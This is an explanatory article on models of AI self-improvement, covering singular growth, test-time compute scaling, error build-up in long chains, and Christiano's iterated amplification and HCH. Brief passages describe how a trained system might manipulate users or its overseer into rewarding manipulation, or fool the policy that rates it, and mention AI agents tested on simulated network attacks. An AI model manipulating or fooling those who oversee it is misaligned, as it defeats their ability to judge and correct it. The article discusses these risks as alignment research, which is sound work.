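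The two conditions are independent. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second is singular, even though its gains are much smaller. If its first round lasts a month, it completes infinitely many rounds in a little over eight years. By the time its gains add up to 20, it has completed about 270 million rounds, and each new round lasts less than a hundredth of a second. No process of training and testing could run that fast, so for real AI systems the theorem is mainly a reason to doubt singular growth.

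### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

The best-known example of shrinking generation times comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), in which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined machines that could do the work of computer scientists. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff expected it to halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, because the community would be twice as large.

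In the simplified version Ord uses, AI does all the research and runs on the computers it improves. The doublings of computer speed then take two years, one year, half a year and so on, like the designs in Chalmers's example, and growth is singular after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that growth can still be singular when speed increases less than exponentially from one generation to the next. It is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first, but n times is too slow.

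Solomonoff's equations also include a budget. If a year's spending would at first buy enough AI researchers to match the whole human community, their number becomes infinite in the equations after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling computing prices soon make up for the smaller budget.

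That result assumes that twice as many researchers always cut costs twice as fast, with no duplicated work and no increase in difficulty. The chip industry, however, has needed ever more researchers to keep improving at the same pace. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

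### Fast growth that never becomes infinite

The doubling time can shrink while the generation time stays constant. If every round takes six months and multiplies A first by 2, then by 4, then by 16, and so on, the doubling time falls towards zero, but growth is never singular. So the falling doubling time of METR's time horizon is some evidence of super-exponential growth on that measure, but not of singular growth.

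Continuous models also allow growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity, though only in a narrow range of cases. If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate is proportional to log A, which rises slowly but without limit. Starting from about 2.7, A reaches 15 at t = 1, about 1,600 at t = 2 and over 500 million at t = 3, but it never becomes infinite. Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. A small amount of duplication or growing difficulty would prevent it, so the case matters little in continuous models. If rounds have a minimum length, however, every r above 1 produces super-exponential growth without a singularity.

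### A floor on generation time

Some of the time each round takes is hard to remove. Rewriting a scaffold is quick, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. AI may considerably shorten the generation times of the slower loops without bringing any of them close to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one faster, and that validating new systems may require more resources over time.

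Suppose that every round doubles A and that rounds take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5. If they went on halving, A would be infinite after 24 months. If they can't get shorter than one month, A instead goes on doubling every month, which is ordinary exponential growth at about 4,000-fold a year. The acceleration ended when the rounds stopped getting shorter. (It would continue if each round also brought a larger percentage gain than the last, as happens when r is above 1.)

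Ord thinks growth could plausibly start as an exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as AI takes over the work and shortens the rounds, and settle into a faster exponential at machine speed before levelling off. This would still be a drastic change. Even if AI only made research ten times faster and the curve kept its old shape, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### The recursive reproduction number

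Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches much the same threshold by asking whether a small extra gain grows or fades from one development cycle to the next. It grows if the "recursive reproduction number", R = χa/σ, is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. Here a is how strongly a gain in research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing and other bottlenecks on the way to the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. In Jones's model with AI labour, χa is λ and σ is β, so R is λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when r is.

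Burtsev's version adds the delay before an improvement becomes useful in research. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, a small extra gain takes at least six months to double, however much compute a company adds. With the same delay and an R of 1.1, doubling takes at least three and a half years. A loop could therefore cross the threshold long before anyone noticed, while a rapidly improving company with a large budget might be below it. Burtsev also allows for improvements that spread between laboratories. Two laboratories with an R of 0.7 each could accelerate together if each also passed on gains worth 0.4 to the other, because the combined figure would be 1.1.

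### Whether early data can reveal an explosion

Jafari and colleagues propose a practical test in which a laboratory logs its systems' capability and rate of improvement, estimates the elasticity of that rate with respect to capability, and treats a value above 1 as a warning. Ord objects that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out singular growth unless we assume the form of the equation, because whether capability becomes infinite depends on its entire future path. A high elasticity now may fall later, as in a growth spurt, or a low one may rise.

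Rising growth rates are not enough to make capability infinite in finite time either. If capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would increase about 300-fold in a year but remain finite at every later date. This distinction hardly matters for most practical purposes, because a company or a government needs to know about the next hundredfold increase. A measured elasticity is much more informative about that increase than about the infinite limit.

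Even with a known equation, the date of a singularity could be uncertain. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models improvements as separate ideas that arrive at random. Each idea multiplies A, and a higher A brings the next one sooner. Suppose each idea adds 10%, the first takes a month on average, and the arrival rate is proportional to A. The expected date of the singularity is then 11 months away, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 months. As the expected remaining time shrinks, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion, so when 11 days are expected to remain, it is about 2.4 days. We may also be unsure how strongly the arrival rate depends on A. If the true value might be arbitrarily close to the threshold, the chance of a date later than t falls only in proportion to 1/t, which makes the expected date infinitely far away.

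### Ceilings

Growth could also stop because A reaches a limit. The standard way to model this is to subtract a term that is tiny at first:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

A then levels off at a ceiling, K. When A is 1% of K, it grows only 1% slower than an exponential, and when A is half of K, it grows 50% slower. Early data therefore contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

Ord distinguishes several possible ceilings on this growth. The highest is the limit of intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. A lower ceiling is what intelligence can achieve with the resources at hand. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible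 computer, and the best neural network far worse than the best algorithm. Training data may lack what people know but never write down. Flaws in the first system in the chain may also stop the process before it reaches any of these limits.

Jafari and colleagues use the physical limits of data centres, including power supply, cooling, memory and communication bandwidth, to derive upper bounds on the rate of improvement. They show that in some circumstances these bounds alone rule out singular growth. The bounds apply to a given facility, so they constrain a loop that improves only software more than one that also adds buildings and chips.

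A ceiling may also be specific to one approach to AI. In Burtsev's model, research becomes harder as a system nears the limit of its paradigm, and R eventually falls below 1 no matter how high it was before. A new architecture or a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. So intelligence explosions could end at very different levels, and Ord criticises discussions that assume the result would be omniscient or perfectly rational.

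## How much a fixed model gains by reasoning longer

A model that reasons for longer about a question works on its own intermediate output while its weights stay the same. It can write a longer chain of thought, produce many separate answers, check its work more often or use tools more. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) groups these methods as "test-time scaling" because they all apply extra inference compute to a trained model. The gains can be large, but they depend on the kind of problem and on whether there is a way to recognise a correct answer.

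### Why steps in sequence help

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the whole text at once. To produce one token, or fragment of text, it does a huge number of operations in parallel but only a limited number in a row.

Some problems need more operations in a row than that. Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and we want to know where one of them ended up. Theorists widely believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for arbitrarily many shuffles. A chain of thought makes the problem easy, because the model can write down the positions after each shuffle and read them back before the next.

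In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a version of this task. Without a chain of thought, the models answered correctly about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five positions. Models that wrote out the intermediate positions learned the task well. Models that were given the intermediate positions as extra training targets, but had to answer without writing them out first, did much worse. So the benefit came mainly from the extra computation rather than the extra training information.

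Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with T steps of chain of thought can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. In the proof, each step computes one gate's output and writes it down for later steps to use. This fits an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots before its answer and did no better than when it answered directly. The dots took up as much space as reasoning would have but contained no intermediate results.

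In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that the problems a transformer can solve depend heavily on how the number of reasoning steps grows with the length of the question, n. About log n steps add little. Intuitively, this is because a chain of log₂ n yes-or-no steps has only n possible versions, few enough to examine in parallel. About n steps are enough to track the cups, or to imitate any other machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states. If the number of steps can grow as n², n³ or any other fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

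*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can imitate any computer program if there is no limit on the length of its reasoning chain. Fixed weights therefore put no absolute limit on what a model can compute, but the length of the chain does. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a simple computer could reproduce a chain of t steps in roughly t² steps of its own, provided the chain is at least as long as the question. That bound means doubling the chain makes at most about four times as much computation available, however good the weights are.

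These theorems show that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, not that training will find them. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the models learned to imitate correct intermediate steps that the researchers had written, but nobody can write those steps for an unsolved problem. A model that could in principle carry out the right procedure may still never find it.

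### One long chain or many short ones

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that many important problems, including mathematics questions and physical simulation, need more sequential computation, which extra parallel computation cannot replace. In their example, many easy Sudoku puzzles might take the same total work as one hard puzzle, but adding people speeds up only the easy ones, because each square in the hard puzzle depends on the others.

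The hypothesis concerns the hardest cases of a problem. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues accept that a parallel method might solve most cases that arise in practice, or get close enough to be useful. For problems that need an exponential amount of work, the amount matters more than the order in which it is done. They also cite experiments on four sets of mathematics problems, in which longer chains of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total.

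A larger comparison was less one-sided. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) split the token budget of one long attempt among ten shorter ones. The average score rose on all five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it rose from 42% to 61%, but on the mathematics problems of FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. However, they counted a question as solved if any of the ten attempts was right, which is much easier than getting most of them right. Even by that standard, three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, as the serial hypothesis would predict.

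### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

Graphs of accuracy against inference compute usually show compute on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in inference compute commonly takes a model from about 20% to about 80% on a test. If that rise follows a straight line and an answer costs $1 at 20%, it costs $10 at 50% and $100 at 80%.

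Accuracy therefore rises much more slowly than compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points, even 3.3-fold growth a year, the estimated rate for the supply of AI chips, would add only about 16 points a year. The score would rise in a straight line until it neared 100%, while the compute supplied from outside the model grew exponentially.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord had already warned that a straight line on these graphs is little evidence that a model reasons well. Exponentially rising costs are typical of brute force, such as trying the same approach thousands of times and picking out any attempt that works, and researchers who did this with language models got similar-looking lines. One version of OpenAI's o3 spent about $3,000 on each ARC-AGI puzzle, although an untrained person would solve one for about $3. Ord suggests looking for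 a steeper line or a higher plateau, because making every answer cheaper by a constant factor does not change how fast the costs rise.

The slope depends partly on the model's training. In one of Ord's examples, reinforcement learning made a model somewhat better at any given length of reasoning, but most of the gain came from its new ability to use chains of reasoning about 30 times longer.

### Recent measurements

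The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the best recent curves, in a study by McFadyen and colleagues. The study ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five tests, with much larger budgets than usual. The last column below is a calculation from their results that assumes a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
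|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

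Scores on TerminalBench seem to rise little with extra tokens, but the token budget grew by only about a third. The gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to that on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only twelve problems. HealthBench shows a clearer plateau, since a 600-fold increase in budget made almost no difference to scores.

These gains overstate what an ordinary user would get. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the runs, the model also learned whether each answer was correct. This feedback raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away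 from it.

The feedback matters because extra attempts are much less useful when there is no way to tell which one succeeded. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the strongest gains in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics, where a model can often check its own work by running something. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It found no plateau, but McFadyen and colleagues later saw the strongest model they tested level off on the same attack, near the top of the scale.

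The simpler methods in *s1* (2025) eventually stopped improving or reached the limit on how much text the model could hold. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no general law for the returns, because they depend on the method, the difficulty of the questions and the accuracy of the feedback.

### Returns measured in task length

The returns look better on a time-horizon scale. AISI measured cybersecurity tasks by how long they take humans, and estimated the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Task length therefore grew sevenfold for a twentyfold increase in tokens, which is still slower than linear growth but much faster than logarithmic.

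The reason is probably that longer tasks take more work. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person needs, as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. By that estimate, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The token counts in AISI's rounded examples rise considerably faster, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's, so the exponent may not hold over the whole range. A model with too small a token budget can fail at a task it could otherwise complete. The simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

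At small budgets, returns can grow faster than compute. In a comment on an essay about inference scaling, Ord estimated by eye that some models' time horizons at first grow as the fifth power of compute or faster. Doubling the compute would then make the horizon at least 32 times as long. Returns become poor at larger budgets, much as going from five minutes to ten on an exam helps a person far more than going from nine hours to ten.

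Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that people confuse two kinds of spending. An AI system may use more tokens because the task is larger, and if it uses ten times as many on a task that would take a person ten times as long, it is no less efficient than before. Inference scaling in the narrower sense means spending more relative to the cost of human work. This distinction seems right, and it means higher spending on a longer task is not enough to show diminishing returns.

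Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects to Ord's pessimism for a different reason, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. That is true, but it falls because models improve and computing gets cheaper, and a fixed model gets no better at using its tokens.

Newer models get more out of a large token budget. AISI found that the upward trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models gained mostly by solving harder problems and succeeding more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens. So progress in training and extra inference compute reinforce each other, although in these experiments neither the long reasoning nor its results caused the better training.

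### When longer reasoning hurts

More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models questions such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but the questions also contained irrelevant code or statements about probability. On the version with probabilities, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. It often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

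DeepSeek-R1 had a larger drop, from 70% to 30%, on questions with five distractions. The researchers let the model choose how long to reason, then compared its shorter and longer answers to each question. A model may reason longest when it is already confused, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning. On a set of logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 did better when told to think longer, but when it chose how long to think, its longer answers were less accurate.

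The drop in Claude Opus 4's performance in the controlled test is better evidence that extra reasoning can do harm. But the researchers designed these questions to produce the effect, and they did not find it on standard arithmetic tests. Longer reasoning usually helps or does no harm, and is most likely to fail when a model keeps looking for complexity in a simple question.

### How errors build up in a chain

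If one mistake ruins a piece of work, small differences in reliability matter enormously. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain has even odds of surviving 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has even odds of surviving 693. In general, if each step succeeds with probability p and the errors are independent, the length at which the odds are even is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

For small error rates, this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns (2025)* uses this relationship to argue that slow progress on short tasks can hide fast progress on long ones. Suppose successive models get 99%, 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875% of steps right. Each gain is half the last, as with the designer in Chalmers's example, but the chains they can manage grow from 69 steps to 138, 277 and 554. Whether this counts as a fizzle or as exponential growth depends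 on whether we care about accuracy on single steps or about finishing whole projects.

Ord's half-life model, which *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises, applies the same idea to time. It assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under this assumption, a system with a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task has an 80% chance of completing a 3.2-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of up to about nine minutes. A system can therefore have a long time horizon and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised.

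The formula is too simple to predict success on individual tasks. GPT-5 always succeeds on some tasks of one to three hours and always fails on others, so length alone does not determine the chance of failure. Errors are also not independent. A model can correct its own mistakes, which makes long chains more feasible than the formula suggests. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models make more mistakes when their input contains their earlier mistakes, though the effect is weaker in models that reason before each answer.

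### Voting on every step

One way to reduce errors is to do each step several times and take the majority answer. If each try has a 1% chance of error and the tries are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. The chain then has even odds of surviving about 2,300 steps instead of 69, at three times the cost per step. With five tries per step it can last about 70,000 steps, and with seven about two million.

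Voting on each step takes much less computation than repeating the whole chain. A chain of 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, so repeating it would take thousands of runs and a way to recognise success. With three votes on each step, one run succeeds about three times out of four. The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the length.

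*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applies this idea in a system called MAKER. MAKER had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER solved this version without a mistake. It used a separate call to a language model for each move, discarded answers that looked unreliable and kept sampling until one answer had appeared sufficiently more often than the others.

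The researchers supplied the strategy, and each call only had to apply it to the current position. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that unreliable steps can make up a reliable process, but it leaves open whether a model could find such a strategy or divide up a less orderly problem. Voting also doesn't correct errors that the votes share. If a model misunderstands one step in a thousand in the same way every time, its chance of finishing without an error is below half beyond 693 steps, however many votes it takes. If it gets a step wrong 60% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

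### Models that call themselves

A long chain of reasoning eventually exceeds a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab got around this limit by storing a long input outside the model. The model writes code to search the input and cut it into pieces, calls itself on some of the pieces and combines the results. This method let models handle inputs up to about a hundred times longer than their context windows. It also improved their results on some inputs that would have fit in the window.

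The calls form a tree, where errors spread differently than in a single chain, but every call still goes to the same model. The gain comes from showing the model a smaller and more relevant piece of the problem each time, so it depends on how well the model can divide the problem.

### A billion tokens for one task

Longer reasoning can be worthwhile even with logarithmic returns if one result is valuable enough. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress where earlier models could not, on MirrorCode tasks that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

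Programming suits this kind of persistence because a model can run its code and correct what fails. We would also need to know how far the same model gets with smaller budgets to measure how quickly its performance improves as the budget grows.

### Why the next question starts from the same place

During a run, earlier results help with later ones. A model can use a lemma it has just proved or avoid an approach that has failed. The measured curves already include this help, and at large budgets they still mostly show that each further gain takes more reasoning than the last. The model doesn't retain these results after the run, so it would have to repeat the work if someone asked the same question again.

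Ord describes inference scaling as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence. In the growth equation, the model's capability at a given budget stays constant, so it gains no ability that would speed up the next round of improvement. A larger budget improves the answers, but the extra compute comes from outside the system.

The loop can compound only if something it produces, such as a useful program or an answer to train on, stays in use after the run.

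## How iterated amplification works

Iterated amplification preserves the results of extra reasoning by training a model on them. A person and a weak model work through questions together, slowly. A new model then learns to give their answers quickly, and it replaces the weak model in the next round. Paul Christiano developed the scheme in essays from 2016 onwards and tested it with colleagues at OpenAI in 2018. He wanted to train systems that can do more than people can and are still aligned, meaning that they try to do what people want. He did not intend the scheme as a forecast of how fast AI would improve.

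### Work that nobody can score

Training needs some kind of verifier, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what could serve as one. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. Neither can score the design of a city's transit system, because the task is too big for one person to judge and seeing how well the system works would take about ten years.

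If developers train a system on something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, it might get very good at raising that number by manipulating users. Training a system to imitate people is safer, but it limits the system to roughly what people can already do.

Christiano proposed defining a procedure that turns any policy into a better one, instead of trying to define good behaviour. A policy here is a rule that gives an output for every input, so a trained model and a person answering questions for an hour are both policies.

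### Amplification

Iterated amplification starts with a weak question-answering system, A. The amplified system, A⁺, is a person answering questions within a time limit, using A as often as they like along with any other tools.

In Christiano's example, the person asks A whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and A answers "I don't know." The person then asks how to quantify solubility, and A answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. When the person asks how much of each dissolves in a litre of water, A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. A supplied every fact used in this answer but could not have combined them itself.

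A⁺ gives better answers than A but takes far longer to run. Christiano usually assumed that A takes a second and the person has a day, which is enough time for 86,400 calls one after another, or more if several copies of A run at once. The loop can start from a policy that never outputs anything, which Christiano writes as ∅. Then ∅⁺ is what the person can do alone in a day.

The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of A to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies together are only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth training on. The copies can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if the task is hard to do in parallel.

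### Distillation and the loop

A⁺ is too slow to use for everything, so the next step is to distil it into a fast model. With H for the person, the whole scheme is:

```
A ← a model that answers at random
repeat:
    A⁺ ← Amplify(H, A)     # slow: H works with many calls to A
    A  ← Distill(A⁺)       # fast: a new A learns A⁺'s answers
```

In the first round A is useless, so A⁺ is no better than H alone, and the new A learns to answer the easy questions that H can answer without help. In the second round H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones that A can answer. A learns those answers too, so H can then split even harder questions. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay by Christiano, compares this to the way AlphaGo Zero learned to predict the moves it would choose after a long search, although AlphaGo Zero also learned from who won each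 game.

In one version of distillation, the model learns to copy A⁺. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this "imitative amplification". Christiano preferred to have A⁺ rate the model's behaviour and train the model to get high ratings. A model trained on ratings might find good behaviour that A⁺ would not have thought of, but it might also find ways to fool A⁺. With either method, the new A is limited by what A⁺ can demonstrate or judge and by what the learning algorithm can learn.

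Christiano also estimated how much the method would add to the cost of training. If A⁺ costs 1,000 times as much to run as A, but training needs only one call to A⁺ for every 10,000 calls to A, the calls to A⁺ add 10% to the cost of training. If the other safety measures add another 10%, the total overhead is 20%, which Christiano said he would be happy with. Training a long series of separate models would cost much more, unless the early ones were cheap. If each model took a fifth as long to train as its successor, the earlier models together would add only 25% to the cost of the last.

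In a more practical version, developers train one model continuously while it serves as H's assistant. This removes the separate rounds, and the loop takes as long as ordinary training. But it also gives the model some influence over its own ratings. It could learn to manipulate H into rewarding manipulation, so Christiano suggested sometimes using an older copy as the assistant.

### Why the models might stay aligned

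The argument for alignment starts with an aligned H. If amplifying an aligned model gives an aligned A⁺, and distilling an aligned A⁺ gives an aligned model, then every model in the series is aligned. Christiano admitted that a small chance of failure in each round could grow exponentially over many rounds. Amplification would therefore have to make the system more reliable as well as more capable, for example by having several copies check each other.

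Like majority voting, this checking doesn't help when a clever argument would mislead every copy. Christiano hoped to avoid such arguments by splitting each question into pieces too simple to contain one. In 2017 he gave the basic strategy a chance "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually working for one major kind of reinforcement learning.

### How the copies work together

Christiano described a series of designs for amplification, each more flexible than the last. In the simplest, one copy of A reads the question and writes a hint, and a second copy reads both and answers. The pair has twice as long to think as a single copy, and most hints would plausibly be better than none.

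The next design has a leader, also a copy of A, which can create other copies and ask them any question before it answers. In the third, those copies can create copies of their own, so a question can be split repeatedly. Their messages can also contain pointers, which are references to other copies. A message can then point to a copy that has worked something out instead of including everything that copy worked out.

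Finally, Christiano added a large shared memory and let every copy run programs on it. The leader now receives only the input's location in memory, so the group can work on inputs far too long for any one copy to read. Recursive language models later handled long inputs in a similar way. Christiano's preferred version of this design, meta-execution, also gives the first copy a budget of, say, a billion operations. Whenever a copy asks a question, it must give up part of its budget for computing the answer.

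A round of amplification can make a system better at most things but worse at some, because some skills are hard to divide among copies. A person who learned to translate French by seeing many examples may not know how they do it, and so can't split up the work. If each copy sees only a fragment of a sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system might know no French at all. Christiano was willing to accept such losses as long as the group could make up for them by learning from outside sources.

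### Reachability and obstructions

To ask how far the loop can go, Christiano defined which policies are reachable from which. Let 𝒜 be the set of policies that we can run efficiently, such as all those that a ten-layer neural network can implement. Write A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise in practice. Then C is reachable from A if either

- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
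- some policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

Policy C is reachable from policy A if there is a chain of policies from A to C in which the amplification of each policy is at least as good as the next policy. Every policy in the chain must belong to 𝒜, because distillation has to fit it into a fast model. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅.

The definition guarantees that a route exists, but not that anyone can find it. A slightly worse policy might have a better amplification, in which case always distilling the best available policy would lead to a dead end. Christiano wrote in a later essay that, for the scheme to work, a more capable policy should never have a less capable amplification.

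An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 has an amplification as good as even one policy in 𝓗. If the loop starts in 𝓛, it stays there however many rounds it runs. Whenever some policies are unreachable from A, an obstruction exists. Let 𝓛 contain A and every policy reachable from A, and let 𝓗 contain the rest. If a policy in 𝓛 had an amplification as good as some policy in 𝓗, that second policy would be reachable from A and so would belong in 𝓛.

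Christiano's example of an obstruction is a random function stored in his head. The function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible string of zeros and ones. The only way to learn its value for a string is to read the string to Christiano, one digit per second, and hear his answer.

Suppose the time limit for amplification is N seconds. Let 𝓛 contain all the policies that someone could implement knowing f only for strings of up to N digits. When we amplify one of these policies, it provides no information about f for longer strings, and there isn't time to read Christiano a longer string. The amplified policy therefore needs only the same values of f, so any efficient version of it is also in 𝓛. With a limit of one day, or 86,400 seconds, no number of rounds brings the value of f for a string of 86,401 digits within reach, whereas one more second per round would help because there would be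 time to read Christiano the whole string.

Whether this matters depends on what f encodes. If f is noise, nobody needs it. If it encodes details of Christiano's values, the system will lack a subtle understanding of what he wants, but it could still avoid obvious disasters, stay under human control and learn more later. The worst case is that f encodes how to make accurate predictions, because a rival system with this knowledge could outcompete one without it.

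### What the loop converges to

Suppose distillation is perfect, so each new model behaves exactly like the A⁺ it learned from. The policy ∅⁺ is H working alone, and ∅⁺⁺ is H with calls to ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ is just H, ∅⁺⁺ is equivalent to one copy of H asking other copies questions. The same substitution works for every later round, so each amplified policy is a simple computation that uses only H.

The human labour these computations require grows exponentially. If H asks ten questions in a day's work, ∅⁺ takes one day, ∅⁺⁺ takes 11 and ∅⁺⁺⁺ takes 111. The tenth policy takes about 1.1 billion days, or three million years. Distillation avoids this work by training a fast model to approximate the answers the rest of the tree would have given. In the tenth round, H still spends one day on a question and makes ten calls to that model.

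Christiano argued that the series converges to a fixed point, Ω, a policy that further amplification leaves unchanged. This requires what he called "some simple ergodicity assumptions". He did not spell them out, but they presumably mean that the answers at the bottom of the tree matter less as the tree gets deeper. If so, Ω depends on who H is, how long H has and how the copies communicate, but not on the model that started the loop.

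Ω is very similar to HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), an essay he first posted in 2016, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on forever. Christiano thought this was the best available way to say precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be.

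If every Hugh passes on the question unchanged, nobody ever answers it. A reader suggested in the comments that Hugh should answer whatever he can and split up whatever he can't. For instance, he might see that a mathematical conjecture would follow from three lemmas and ask for a proof of each. The copy with the first lemma might split it again, until the pieces are easy enough to prove directly.

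If a chain of questions can instead lead back to an earlier question, more than one set of answers fits the definition of HCH. Another reader imagined an answer that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. Every copy of Hugh would then repeat it because the others did, which would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that we would have to rule out bad solutions like this one and could not count on the method to find the good one.

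Real versions of HCH have to replace the perfect machine with an algorithm that exists. One version uses a prediction algorithm, P, to predict what a person would say after consulting that same version. Christiano noted that such a system can't be more capable than P. He guessed that it would probably be less capable than P, while a version based on reinforcement learning would probably be as capable as its learning algorithm.

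### A physics textbook by people who don't know calculus

The loop can't reach a policy that does something Ω can't do, so it is limited by what an enormous number of people could achieve if each worked for only a day. Christiano's test case is writing a very good textbook on general relativity when H has never encountered calculus. No copy of H can learn the theory in a day, so the group has to write clear, correct sentences about something that none of its members understands. Christiano said this "sounds like a hard problem".

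A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked what ten levels of people could do if each had a day and ten questions, the three-million-year tree described above. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers, but added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

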